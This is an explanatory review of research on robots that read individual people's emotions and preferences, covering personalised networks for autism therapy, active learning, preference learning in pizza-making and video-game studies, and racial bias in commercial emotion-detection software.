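Autistic people often express their feelings in ways that others don't expect, and these ways vary widely from person to person. Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy*, had already analysed the same sessions, along with those of one more boy, whose recording was too poor for the later study. Two therapists scored the child's engagement in each attempt at a task from 0, if the child walked away, to 5, if the child responded immediately. They also scored the child's mood and facial expressiveness. Most of the children's faces showed little or no movement, and expressiveness was almost uncorrelated with engagement (below 0.20).

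At least seven children looked unhappy and listless on average but engaged well with the tasks. A network that learned from the other children that a gloomy, motionless child has stopped paying attention would misread these seven, and a robot that relied on it might interrupt a child who was concentrating. According to the 2017 paper, a child who looks sleepy or bored may have shut down because of intense arousal that doesn't show.

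### From missing signals to a layer for each child

In 48% of the data, at least one type of signal was missing, for example because the child had turned away from the camera or refused to wear the wristband. The network handles these gaps with its first layer, an autoencoder, which is trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it from the compressed version. This layer reduces nearly 400 measurements of the face, body, voice and physiology to 250 numbers. These signals often change together, so the compressed version can partly make up for a missing one. If a child's face is hidden, flapping arms and a racing heart still indicate excitement.

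A good reconstruction may still leave out what matters for reading the child, so the training also rewards useful compression:

loss = 0.2 × reconstruction error + 0.8 × error in the predicted valence, arousal and engagement

The next layer adds 15 scores from the Childhood Autism Rating Scale (CARS), on which a therapist rates things like imitation, activity level and verbal communication. Higher totals mean more severe difficulties. The scores can affect how the network uses the other signals, for example by giving less weight to the voice of a child who rarely speaks. Because they stay the same throughout a session, they can't show that a child has just lost interest.

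The 15 CARS scores also help identify each child, because two children are unlikely to have the same set. Even a few background details can be surprisingly useful for prediction. Li and colleagues' survey of personalisation methods describes a competition in recognising personality from recorded conversations, where a model that used only age, gender and the number of sessions came second. The shared network that Rudovic and colleagues used for comparison also received the CARS scores, so it could already distinguish between the children to some extent.

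After this, the network branches. A Serbian boy's data pass through a layer for Serbia, then one for Serbian boys, and finally layers specific to him.

The researchers first train a single network on all 35 children, then copy its weights into every branch, so each child's layers start with what the network learned from everyone. In the first round of fine-tuning, a child's data adjust only the layers on that child's path. Some of those layers are shared, so data from one Serbian boy also change how the network reads the others. In the second round, the data adjust only the child's own layers. The researchers kept the steps small in the first round because a faster method had quickly overfitted the deeper layers and lost the shared knowledge.

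An example with invented numbers shows why borrowing helps. Suppose a girl was engaged in 4 of 10 labelled clips of her wriggling, while other children were engaged in 80% of such clips. A model trained only on her 10 clips would estimate a 40% chance that she is engaged when she wriggles, but that is very little evidence. A model that counted the other children's data as 30 more clips would estimate (4 + 24) / 40, or 70%. If she had 300 clips and was engaged in 120 of them, the estimate would fall to (120 + 24) / 330, or 44%, because most of the data would be her own. The network doesn't use this formula, but starting from shared weights and changing them gradually has a similar effect.

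### What the personal layers added

Rudovic and colleagues measured accuracy with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. For two sets of ratings of the same moments, their version works out as

ICC = 2 × covariance / (variance of the first set + variance of the second set)

The ratings therefore have to rise and fall together, and by similar amounts.

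| Ratings compared | Valence | Arousal | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists with one another | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Personalised network with the therapists' average | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Shared network with the therapists' average | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Support vector regression with the therapists' average | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Linear regression with the therapists' average | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

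Personal layers raised the average score by 3 to 5 points. The personalised network was significantly better than the shared one for 24 of the 35 children on valence, 23 on arousal and 31 on engagement. It was significantly better on all three for only 15 children. Accuracy varied much more between children than between the two networks, and the personalised network's scores had a standard deviation of 16 to 24 points across children.

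Personalisation mostly helped children for whom the shared network already worked moderately well. There was little left to improve for children for whom it worked very well. The personal layers hardly helped the children for whom it worked badly, and the researchers think these children needed more data.

For the two girls in Japan, the personalised network did worse than the shared one. They were the only children in their branch, and the network overfitted their data. A separate layer for Japanese girls makes sense only if they share something that the boys lack, and data from only two girls isn't enough to tell whether they do. The researchers could have avoided this problem by adding a branch only when it improved results on data kept out of training.

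The network's average score of 0.59 is higher than the therapists' 0.55, but this doesn't mean it read the children better than a therapist would. The researchers compared the network with the average of three therapists' ratings, which cancels some of each person's errors. Another equally reliable therapist could expect to score about 0.65 against that average. Rudovic and colleagues say their result doesn't show that humans are worse at the task, but they also call the network "less biased", which is hard to justify because it learned from the therapists' ratings.

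The version of the ICC that the researchers report also doesn't penalise a constant difference between two sets of ratings, although they describe it as doing so. A network that rated every moment's valence 0.3 too high could still score 1. The network did overestimate valence in the session that the researchers used to show how a robot might summarise therapy. A robot that offered a break whenever its estimate of valence fell below a fixed level would therefore offer too few breaks.

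### Neighbouring moments in training and testing

The researchers randomly split the data from each child's single session, using 40% for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 40% for testing. This was an easy within-person test. The 35 sessions of 25 minutes produced about 500,000 samples, or nine to ten per second. If the researchers split the data sample by sample, there is a 95% chance (1 − 0.6⁶) that at least one of the six samples nearest a test sample, three before and three after, went into training. Nearly every test sample would then have a training sample within about a third of a second. The networks that scored 99% on familiar faces in the error-detection study by Parreira and colleagues had the same advantage.

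The moderate scores suggest that this network memorised much less. But the comparison between the two networks is still doubtful, because layers that belong to one child are well suited to memorising that child's session. *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions* (Shi, Groechel and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the overlap in time probably explains the improvement. Rudovic co-wrote the paper, so he was partly criticising his own earlier work.

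The significance tests compared the two networks over ten random divisions of the same 25 minutes, so the result didn't depend on one lucky division. But the tests don't show how either network would do on another day, when the child might be tired or bored with the robot. The 2018 network also couldn't be used with a new child until researchers added and trained new layers.

### Whose judgement the network learned

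The reference labels came from five therapists, two from Japan and three from Serbia, who watched the recordings and rated them continuously. Their instructions described the ends and the middle of each scale. For engagement, a child who responded at once and paid full attention scored +1, one who looked elsewhere and complied only after several repetitions scored 0, and one who ignored the therapist and the robot or walked away scored −1.

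The researchers then shifted each therapist's ratings by up to two seconds to align them, and averaged the ratings of the three therapists who agreed most. This removes outlying ratings, but the therapist who gave them may be the one who understood the child. It could also favour therapists who share a cultural background. If the three Serbian therapists misread Japanese children in the same way, the researchers would keep their ratings and discard those of the two Japanese therapists. The 2017 paper had already described the influence of culture on such ratings as an unsolved problem.

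A more basic difficulty is that the raters judged autistic children by signs common among non-autistic people. The researchers told them to do this in the 2017 analysis, and the 2018 instructions list many of the same cues, such as clapping for joy and looking away for boredom. Rudovic and colleagues cite evidence that non-autistic people have difficulty recognising autistic people's emotional expressions. Autistic people, like people in general, often look away while working out an answer. If the raters took this for boredom, the network learned to make the same mistake, which was then counted as correct in the ICC.

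In this study, "accurate" means only that the network agreed with adults who were watching, whereas the label in EMPATHIC was money that participants actually gained or lost.

The engagement score from 2017 is less open to interpretation, because it depends mainly on how many prompts a child needed before doing the task. The two therapists agreed on 92.4% of these scores, compared with 75.8% for valence and 67.4% for arousal. But the score measures compliance, and a child who hates the card game may still answer at once because an adult has asked. A robot that classified this as enjoyment would keep offering the game.

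### What differed besides culture

The researchers used DeepLift, a method that traces a network's output back to its inputs, to find which signals drove the estimates of engagement. Body movement had opposite effects on the estimates in the two countries. According to Robohub, Japanese children moved more when they were highly engaged, while large movements in Serbian children were associated with disengagement. If so, a network trained only on Japanese children would rate a restless Serbian child as engaged.

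The reversal may be real but have causes other than culture. The Serbian children had an average CARS score of 40.3, compared with 31.8 in Japan, and were almost two years older on average. The seating also seems to have differed, since the rating instructions refer to children wriggling in a chair in Serbia and on the floor in Japan. A child on the floor can roll about and still watch the robot, but large movements in a chair may mean the child is about to leave it. Different therapists ran the sessions and filled in the CARS forms in each country.

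Some of the differences came from the equipment. Estimates from physiology alone had an ICC above 0.50 in Japan but only about 0.30 in Serbia. The researchers call this a possible cultural difference, but also report that the Serbian children moved more, which often caused faulty wristband readings.

In 2017 Rudovic and colleagues tried to separate culture from severity by comparing eight children from each country with CARS scores between 33 and 43. Engagement still differed between the groups (p = 0.05). The researchers were right not to draw a causal conclusion, because the result was borderline, came from only 16 children, and matching on CARS did not control for the seating or the therapists.

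Their other figures don't show a reversal. In both countries, children with higher average arousal, which the therapists judged partly from movement, also tended to be more engaged. The correlation was 0.74 in Japan and 0.38 in Serbia, but with so few children the difference could easily be chance. These correlations compare children with one another, so a child who is active on average could still move most when losing interest.

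A country layer can improve a network's estimates whatever caused the differences, since it adjusts for the chair and the therapist as well as for culture. But if the robot moved to another clinic in Belgrade where the children sat on the floor, the layer for Serbia might make the estimates worse than having no layer at all. Researchers would need recordings from several clinics in each country to find out what such a layer has learned.

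### New children and later days

In the same year, *CultureNet* (Rudovic, Utsumi and colleagues, 2018) tested how well networks could estimate engagement from face images alone in children who were not in the training data. The 30 children again came from Asia and Europe, and each had one therapy session. Networks trained without any data from a child estimated that child's engagement poorly overall, which agrees with the poor results of error detectors on new people. Adding a small amount of the child's data significantly improved the estimates for the rest of that child's recordings. Since each child had only one session, the improvement may again have come partly from familiar lighting and posture.

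Shi and colleagues ran a harder test, using data from a robot tutor that played maths games on a tablet with young autistic children in their homes for a month. They used 19 sessions from four children, about eight hours in total. They trained each model on a child's earlier sessions and tested it on the next one, so no test moment had a near-copy in the training data. The models classified valence and arousal as negative or not.

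The personalised model balanced the child's own data against data from the other three children:

error = α × error on this child's earlier sessions + (1 − α) × error on the other children

The model uses only this child's data when α = 1 and only the other children's data when α = 0. The researchers chose α separately for each child by checking which value worked best on that child's earlier data.

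The table shows AUC scores, where guessing would score 0.5. The figures for the first and last sessions are simple averages over the four children, while those for all sessions are the researchers' weighted averages.

| Measure and session tested | Child's own data only | Other children's data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, first tested session | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Arousal, last session | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
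| Arousal, all tested sessions | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Valence, first tested session | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Valence, last session | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Valence, all tested sessions | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

After a single session, a model trained on a child's own data performed worse than one trained on data from three other children. The gap narrowed later, and by the last session it hardly mattered which model the robot used. Combining the two sources of data gave a small but statistically significant improvement over all sessions. This is the best evidence that personalisation helps these children on a new day, although it comes from only four children, and the paper's first author provided the labels, with other people checking 20% of them.

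A model trained on three other children did well even though autistic children differ so much. One reason may be that the children sometimes moved partly out of view. When the software couldn't find the face or body, the models mostly classified the moment as negative. This clue works for any child who wanders away from the tablet, so a model could get many such moments right without recognizing any expression.

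Personalisation helped most with negative moments, the ones a tutor should respond to, but the F1 score for negative valence was still only 0.60, compared with 0.89 for positive or neutral valence. A robot that intervened whenever the model detected displeasure would often be wrong or too late.

The researchers also tried adapting the models without labels from the child, by matching the overall statistics of the other children's data to the child's. This gave an AUC 15 points lower than adapting with labels. Pioldi and colleagues (2026) had more success with their crash-cart model, which carried information forward from a person's earlier trials, though their data were limited to short recordings and one type of task.

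### Asking only about uncertain clips

Labelling recordings is expensive because an expert has to watch them. Active learning reduces the work by having the model select which clips need labels. Rudovic, Zhang and colleagues (2019) applied it to the autism-therapy recordings in *Multi-modal Active Learning From Human Data*. Four classifiers, for the face, body, voice and physiology, each rated engagement in a one-second clip as low, medium or high, and the majority rating was taken as the answer. Another network used the classifiers' probabilities and confidence levels to decide whether to accept the majority rating or request a label from a human.

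It learned this choice from rewards of +1 for accepting a correct answer, −1 for accepting a wrong one and −0.05 for asking. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, accepting it earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. For one clip on its own, asking is better when

2*p* − 1 < −0.05, so *p* < 0.475

The network should therefore request a label only when the prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. A larger penalty for wrong predictions would make it request labels more often. For each new child, the network first selected clips for labelling, and the researchers used these to fine-tune the four classifiers. The paper reports that this worked better than choosing clips at random or by a standard uncertainty rule.

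*Personalized Estimation of Engagement from Videos Using Active Learning* (Rudovic, Park and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 43 kindergarten children, who did storytelling activities with a robot in up to eight weekly sessions. After each session, an expert labelled the five-second clips for which the network's estimates were uncertain, and the network adapted to the child before the next session. The researchers report large improvements from only a handful of labelled clips per child. They also suggest that a robot could ask the child, "do you want to keep playing?", so that the label comes from the child instead of from an adult's impression.

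Active learning selects the clips that a model is unsure about, so it can miss clips where a model fitted to other people is confident but wrong. For example, if an interpreter used person A's smile rates for person B, its confidence would soon have been too high to trigger a question. An expert should therefore also label a few clips chosen at random, including some where the model is confident. If the model is wrong about several of those, its confidence can't be trusted for that person.

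### What each method can correct

Subtracting a baseline, fine-tuning and sharing layers correct different errors. A simple model of one child's behaviour makes the difference clear:

*x* = *a* + *b* × *e*

Here *x* is how much the child moves, *e* is engagement, *a* is the child's usual restlessness, and *b* is how much movement changes with engagement. If the reversal between Japan and Serbia is real, *b* is positive for a typical child in the Japanese group and negative for one in the Serbian group.

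Suppose the robot subtracts the child's average movement and divides by the standard deviation. Leaving out random noise, the result is

(*x* − mean of *x*) / SD of *x* = ± (*e* − mean of *e*) / SD of *e*

The sign is plus if *b* is positive and minus if *b* is negative. The adjustment removes *a* and the size of *b*, which makes calm and restless children comparable. But it keeps the sign of *b*, and the unlabelled recordings don't show which sign it is. It also removes the child's average engagement, just as subtracting the cook's average frown hid her usual annoyance.

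The 2018 network used this adjustment for some of its inputs. The researchers compared skin conductance with its average over a 30-second window but also kept the unadjusted values, so the network could still detect a lasting change.

Fine-tuning can learn the sign of *b* because it uses labelled moments from the child, and it may not need many. If 70% of a child's labelled clips point to the correct sign, the majority of 5 clips will be right 84% of the time, and the majority of 15 clips 95% of the time. This holds only if the clips are independent, so 15 clips from the same half-minute would be little more useful than one. A full network has thousands of values to adjust instead of one sign, so fine-tuning it on a little data can also make it worse.

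Shared layers need the most data overall because researchers must first collect labels from many people, but each new person can then contribute less data. Li and colleagues found in their survey that about 30% of the work on personalisation used methods of this kind, which train one model for several people or groups at once, and about 19% used fine-tuning. They recommend fine-tuning when a person closely resembles the group but few labels are available for them.

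| Method | Data it needs | What it can correct | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a baseline | Unlabelled recordings of the person in a normal mix of good and bad moments | Different resting levels and, with rescaling, different strengths of expression | Leaves reversed signals reversed and treats a lasting mood as neutral |
| Fine-tuning | A general model and labelled moments from the person | Signals that mean something unusual or opposite in this person | Memorises the examples if there are too few |
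| Shared layers with personal branches | Labels from many people and some from this person | Patterns common to a group, as well as personal ones | Borrows from the wrong group, or from one that is too small |

A robot could combine them by starting with a shared model, adjusting for how expressive the child usually is after the first session, and then fine-tuning on a dozen or more labels from different days. It would still learn any mistakes in those labels.

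## Learning what one collaborator prefers

The therapists in Japan and Serbia rated every child on the same scales, and the people paid to watch the EMPATHIC taxi all wanted it to find passengers, but cooks who work with a kitchen robot may each want something different from it. One wants each ingredient brought only when she needs it, and another wants everything on the counter from the start. Cooks also differ in how strongly they show their feelings. Their reactions depend on both what they want and how expressive they are, so a robot that sees a faint smile can't tell whether the cook is only mildly pleased or is delighted but reserved.

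The formula for a child's movement also works for a cook's smile:

smile strength = *a* + *b* × *v*

Here *v* is how much she values what the robot has done, measured in the seconds she would wait for it, *a* is how much she smiles anyway, and *b* is how strongly she shows her pleasure. Suppose the robot can keep the counter clear, but this delays dinner by 20 seconds. On a day when clearing the counter causes no delay, her smile is 2 points above *a*. If *b* is 0.2, she would wait 10 seconds for a clear counter, so the robot should leave it alone. If *b* is 0.05, she would wait 40 seconds, so the robot should clear it.

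Subtracting her usual smile leaves the product of *b* and *v*. An honest answer to "Would you wait 20 seconds for a clear counter?" is enough for the robot to decide what to do. A yes also shows that *b* is at most 0.1, which would help the robot interpret her later smiles.

### Faces during a video game

Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, tested whether faces help predict preferences when people want different things. They recruited 360 people in the United States to play two games of Space Invaders online with a computer-controlled partner. They kept 194 and excluded the rest for reasons such as a poor connection or too little usable webcam video.

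Each player owned half of the screen and got the points for every enemy destroyed there, whoever fired the shot. In one game, the partner came over to help twice while it still had enemies on its own half. In the other, it came only after clearing its own half. Afterwards, 116 people (60%) preferred the late help, 50 (26%) preferred the early help and 28 (14%) had no preference. *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) summarises an earlier study with the same game, which found that how helpful people considered the partner depended more on how annoying it was than on how many points it had scored for them. A partner designed to maximise a player's score could therefore still be unwelcome.

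Nobody asked the players to be expressive. OpenFace, the toolkit also used for EMPATHIC, measured where they were looking, the position and angle of their heads, and the strength of 17 facial action units. The researchers reduced each game to 59 numbers: how much each measurement varied, and the average and maximum of each action unit. In some versions, they separated the time the partner spent on the player's half from the rest of the game.

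They compared these signals with players' survey answers after each game, such as whether they liked the partner's behaviour and how competent it seemed. They then added game data, such as scores and remaining lives, and personal data, such as personality, age and gaming habits. The table shows macro F1 scores for three possible answers (early, late or no preference). Always answering "late" would score 0.25, and guessing in proportion to the true answers would score about 0.33.

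| Classifier | Survey answers | Survey answers and nonverbal signals | Best version with game or personal data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The researchers trained each model on 193 people and tested it on the remaining one, so each test used an unseen person. Adding nonverbal signals improved three of the four classifiers, by 0.03 to 0.06. But each score is the best result from several versions of the inputs. The paper describes four ways to prepare the survey answers and 20 ways to prepare the nonverbal signals, or up to 80 combinations. The best of 80 noisy scores will usually beat the best of four even if the nonverbal signals are useless, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

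None of the models used nonverbal signals alone, so the study doesn't show how well a robot could do without a questionnaire after every game. The rise from 0.56 to 0.60 suggests that context may help. But no model combined survey answers with game data while leaving out the face, so the face might add nothing once a model has the game data.

In the random forest, the answers about liking the partner and finding it annoying mattered most, unsurprisingly, since those questions come close to asking for the preference itself. The most useful nonverbal measure mainly reflected blinking during the game with late help. People tend to blink less when they concentrate on a screen, so this measure may have reflected how demanding that game was rather than what the player thought of the partner.

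### Reactions that change during an interaction

A person's expressiveness can also change while she is using the robot. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in two sets of recordings. In one, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with a NAO robot and gave it feedback on its performance through the keyboard. In the other, a small robot photographer called Shutter took six pictures of each of 40 people. Before each picture it did four things, such as telling a joke, turning away or asking the person to smile. The researchers added up the strengths of all the action units to measure how active a face was, regardless of whether it was smiling or frowning.

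The robot's spaceship visited the player's side three times in each of games 3 and 4, and once in each of games 5 and 6. Players' faces were more active during all six earlier visits than during the two later ones. They were also more active on the first visit of game 3 than on the third visit of game 4. Candon and colleagues conclude that people's reactions to similar events depended on when the events happened.

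They may be right, but the events were less similar than this suggests. In games 5 and 6 the robot came over only at the end, after destroying all its own enemies, so its visits may have been less of a surprise. In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) describes the original experiment and explains that the robot also reminded people to give feedback in games 3 and 4. Hearing the robot talk could have made people's faces more active, especially if they answered it.

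With the photographer, people's faces became slightly less active over all 24 actions, although the correlations were low. Within each series of four actions before a picture, their faces became more active. They may have been getting ready to smile for the camera, in which case the increase would be weak evidence of what they thought of the robot's latest joke.

Fading reactions are hard to interpret even if the effect is real. A cook who frowned at early peppers in the first week but not in the fourth may have come to like them early (a change in *v*) or given up on the robot (a change in *b*). Candon and colleagues warn that a robot that ignores this could fail to adjust to muted reactions later on. Its designers can't fix this just by amplifying late reactions, because the robot would then misread a cook who has grown content as still displeased.

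### Predicting ratings from traits

If a robot could use a questionnaire to predict how a person gives feedback, it would not have to learn this from scratch. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in *CHARM*, using deliberate ratings. They did not record faces or other spontaneous reactions, so CHARM models how people give feedback when they are teaching.

Researchers at a stand in the atrium of a university building recruited 46 passers-by with snacks. Each person answered questions about their trust in robots, experience with robots, education, teaching experience, teaching style and personality. They then watched simulated robot arms assemble nuts and prepare coffee, with varying skill. Every 30 actions the robot stopped, and the person had five seconds to press one of five emoji buttons, from "Very Dissatisfied" to "Very Satisfied".

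The researchers trained networks to predict these ratings. One network received only a score for how well the robot had just done, calculated from a reward function they had derived from expert demonstrations. CHARM also received the person's questionnaire answers.

| Rating to predict | Random guessing | Robot's score only | Robot's score and traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels | 20% | 32.6% | 55.8% |
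| Positive or negative | 50% | 79.4% | 87.0% |

An improvement of 23 percentage points is surprisingly large, because the traits correlated only weakly with how people rated. The strongest correlation, 0.25, was between experience with robots and how often someone's rating agreed in direction with the calculated score. Fang and colleagues suggest that several traits may act together in ways that a simple correlation misses.

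CHARM's result could also be explained by the network recognizing individual people. Each person gave about 100 of the 4,655 ratings, and because the researchers divided the ratings at random, most of each person's ratings went into training. Like the autism scores in the therapy study, someone's answers to around 28 questions could identify them, and the network could then learn that this person usually presses "Satisfied". The result is good evidence that people have personal rating habits, but it doesn't show that traits predict the habits of someone new. To test that, the researchers would have to hold out all the ratings of some people.

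Even a real correlation of 0.25 would be a poor basis for judging an individual. If both quantities follow normal distributions, someone with above-average experience of robots has a 58% chance of giving above-average ratings in this sense. A robot that took experienced users more seriously would therefore misjudge about 42% of them. It would also be acting on a stereotype, and the people it ignored would struggle to correct it because it would discount their complaints too. Fang and colleagues sensibly left out age, gender and cultural background to avoid contributing to discrimination. But a model can partly infer these traits from education and experience with robots, which often differ between the same groups.

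A rating also isn't necessarily inaccurate because it disagrees with the calculated score. Someone who dislikes watching a robot fumble for a cup may give a low rating to a movement that helps get the coffee made. That rating could reflect the person's taste, and a robot that corrected it would learn to ignore that preference.

A person's own answers avoid some of these problems. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) gave AI models 20 questions along with a participant's answers. This improved the models' predictions of that person's preferences, even when the models already had a personality profile.

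### What a cook's own actions reveal

People who work alongside a robot also show what they want by what they do. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this behaviour in a method called PIE (preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback). In their pizza-making task, a robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who puts the pizza together. The implicit signal is the person's task behaviour, such as adding the pepperoni or sending the olives back, and PIE doesn't use the face.

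The robot has the recipe but must learn how the person wants to work. Some people want the cheese on before the sauce, and some want no more than one ingredient on the counter. Eight numerical weights describe these preferences. PIE assumes the same weights apply to the person's actions and to what the robot should do. For example, if a cook always adds pepperoni before cheese, the robot should bring the pepperoni first.

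People don't always choose what they like best, so PIE treats better actions as exponentially more likely:

P(action | situation) ∝ exp(β × reward of the action)

The reward combines progress on the pizza with the person's preferences. The parameter β describes how consistently the person chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she takes the best action almost every time.

Suppose a cook has pepperoni and cheese in front of her, and adding the pepperoni first is worth 1 more to her than adding the cheese first. At first, the robot assigns equal probability to this preference and its exact opposite.

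| β | Chance that she adds the pepperoni first | Pepperoni-first choices in a row before the robot is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 46 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 |

If the robot sets β too high, it treats slips as strong evidence of a person's preferences. A cook whose true β is 1 will reach for the cheese first by mistake 27% of the time. A robot that assumes a β of 10 would conclude from one such choice that the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that she prefers cheese first, when the correct odds are less than 3 to 1. If the robot sets β too low, it learns too slowly. If it assumed a β of 0.1 for a very consistent cook, it would need 46 choices to learn what it could have learned from one.

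A cook's choices are ambiguous in the same way as a smile. Doubling the consistency parameter β and halving the strength of a preference leaves the probability of choosing pepperoni over cheese unchanged, so these choices alone can't distinguish a careful cook with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference. PIE has an advantage because the robot already knows the value of progress on the pizza. If a cook often sends back toppings that the recipe needs, she is probably choosing carelessly, and the robot can lower β.

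Button presses enter through the same formula. When the person presses "good", PIE counts the robot's action as accepted and everything else it could have done as rejected. When she presses "bad", it does the reverse. The probability of this feedback is

P(accepted actions) = sum of exp(β × reward) over accepted actions / sum of exp(β × reward) over all actions

PIE looks for the weights that make all the feedback so far, from both the buttons and the person's own actions, most probable. If there are ten possible actions, pressing "bad" still leaves nine, whereas "good" singles out one. The cook's next action can help narrow down those nine, for instance if she sets the cheese aside and picks up the pepperoni.

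### Simulated cooks and real ones

Candon and colleagues first tested PIE on 100 simulated interactions of ten pizzas each. They measured error as the distance between the true weights and the robot's estimate. Averaged over three levels of consistency, the final error was 0.25 with buttons only, 0.24 with the simulated person's own actions only, and 0.15 with both, a statistically significant improvement.

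Wrong values of β made learning worse in these simulations. The damage was greatest when the simulated person's β was 1 and the robot assumed 10, so overestimating consistency did more harm than underestimating it. The robot could also rely too little on the buttons. The simulated person always pressed the correct button, but in one condition the robot assumed a β of 0.1 for the presses and so treated them as nearly random. Learning from buttons alone then gave the largest error of all (0.44).

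The simulated people chose their actions by the same formula the robot used to interpret them, and they judged every action the robot took. The simulations therefore show that PIE works when its assumptions are true, but those assumptions may not hold in a kitchen.

Candon and colleagues then recruited 21 people, most of them students, to make three pizzas each with a real robot. Each person first made a practice pizza with a simple preference, which the researchers used to fit two values of β for that person, one for actions and one for button presses. Participants then picked a preference from a list to serve as the reference label, and the experimenter checked that they understood it. The researchers ran the learning afterwards on the recorded data, so the robot didn't adapt during the session.

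| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Person's own actions only | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

Combining the two kinds of feedback gave the smallest error in the weights, but the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The person's actions alone did slightly better than the combination on the robot's behaviour, which is what a cook would notice, but with 21 people that difference means little. Candon and colleagues call the results modest and urge caution in interpreting them. Even with both kinds of feedback, more than a third of the robot's actions would have gone against the person's wishes.

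The experiment may also make actions look more informative than they would be at home. The participants had just chosen a rule from a list and rehearsed it, so they probably followed it more strictly than they follow their own habits. PIE's assumption that one set of weights covers both partners can also fail. A cook may spread ingredients over her own side and still want the robot to keep its side tidy. PIE would wrongly infer that she wants the robot to spread ingredients out too.

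Still, task actions are easier to interpret than faces. Adding pepperoni first has the same effect on the pizza whoever does it, whereas a smile at the pepperoni could mean many things. PIE can therefore describe a person's style with a single number for consistency, as long as she doesn't systematically act against her own preferences. A reaction mapping for faces would need far more than one number per person.

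### Using answers to calibrate a face

Researchers have linked people's nonverbal reactions to their explicit judgements. For *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023) collected the original recordings with the robot photographer. The 40 participants watched videos of their own sessions and rated every robot action from 1 to 7 for proficiency, social appropriateness and entertainment. A neural network then predicted the ratings from facial action units, gaze and head position.

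For people outside the training data, the network's predictions of proficiency were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly less than if it had always guessed the average rating. Its predictions of social appropriateness and entertainment were not significantly better than that guess. These two seem more like matters of taste, so the network did worst where a personal interpreter would be most useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapting the network to individual users might help, but they left this for later work.

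The labels were also frequent, and hardly anyone would provide so many for a kitchen robot every evening. Participants gave 36 ratings for every three photographs. Even with the faster of two procedures, this took them more than four and a half minutes, compared with about two minutes for the interaction itself.

*Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) describes an experiment in which people gave feedback sooner and more often when the robot reminded them before it changed its behaviour rather than afterwards. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a system that watches a person arrange objects, then asks clarification questions to learn preferences that apply more generally. Such feedback and answers teach a robot what a person wants, but these studies did not use them to learn what that person's facial expressions mean.

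That use is still a proposal. In 2023, Candon suggested that a robot that sees an apparently negative reaction could check whether its last action was unwelcome, or ask what it should have done instead. Two years later, she listed as future work how a robot can use implicit feedback to decide when to ask, and how it can use that feedback to qualify an explicit answer. The 2026 pizza study calibrated each person's consistency only for actions and buttons. In her dissertation, Candon notes that PIE treats all feedback alike and that what a robot should do when pieces of feedback conflict is still an open question. In her example, the robot hands Alice a topping and she smiles, but then Bob presses "bad job" and Alice looks sad.

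A rough calculation suggests that calibration could be practical in simple cases. Take people A and B from the beginning, who smile after 60% and 30% of good events and after 10% and 45% of bad ones. Suppose a robot's user smiles like B, but the robot doesn't know whether A's or B's rates apply to her. It asks her whether each of a few events was good or bad, half of them being good, and she answers honestly. Each answer typically multiplies the odds in favour of B's rates by about 1.34, so ten answers would bring them from even to around 19 to 1. Real people don't come in two types, and a robot that had to learn someone's rates from nothing would need more answers.

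As with active learning, the robot should ask some of its questions at random moments, not only when its user looks unhappy. Her answers may also be polite rather than truthful. If she says "fine" to everything, the robot will learn that all her expressions mean approval.

A proper test would have to show that reading the cook's face helps a robot that already has the cook's answers. Researchers could let one robot learn from a cook's occasional answers alone, a second from the answers and a general reaction mapping, and a third from the answers and a mapping that it uses those answers to recalibrate. All three would ask the same number of questions over several evenings, and researchers would count how often each robot did what its cook wanted on a new recipe. If the third robot did no better than the first, its designers could leave out the camera.

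## Unequal errors in expression detectors and the EU limits on emotion recognition

A robot can misjudge a cook even if it has an accurate model of how she shows pleasure, because its software may measure her face badly. These measurement errors are separate from differences in expression between people and cultures, although both lower a detector's accuracy for some groups. If people in one town smile less than people in another, the robot needs data about how they smile to interpret them, but software that misses their smiles has to measure faces better.

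Trained coders can help show whether a difference between groups comes from the software or from the people. Suppose coders find frowns in 30% of the clips of each of two groups, while the software finds them in 28% of the first group's clips and 10% of the second's. The groups frown equally often, and the software misses most of the second group's frowns. If the coders had also found frowns in only 10% of the second group's clips, that group would have frowned less. Coders have biases too, so they should come from more than one group.

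### Black and white basketball players

Bias can also enter when the software interprets a measured movement as an emotion. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue compared how two commercial programs scored Black and white basketball players. The study used the official photographs of 400 NBA players, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*. Rhue reported in The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test* that, on average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's Face API scored them as three times as contemptuous.

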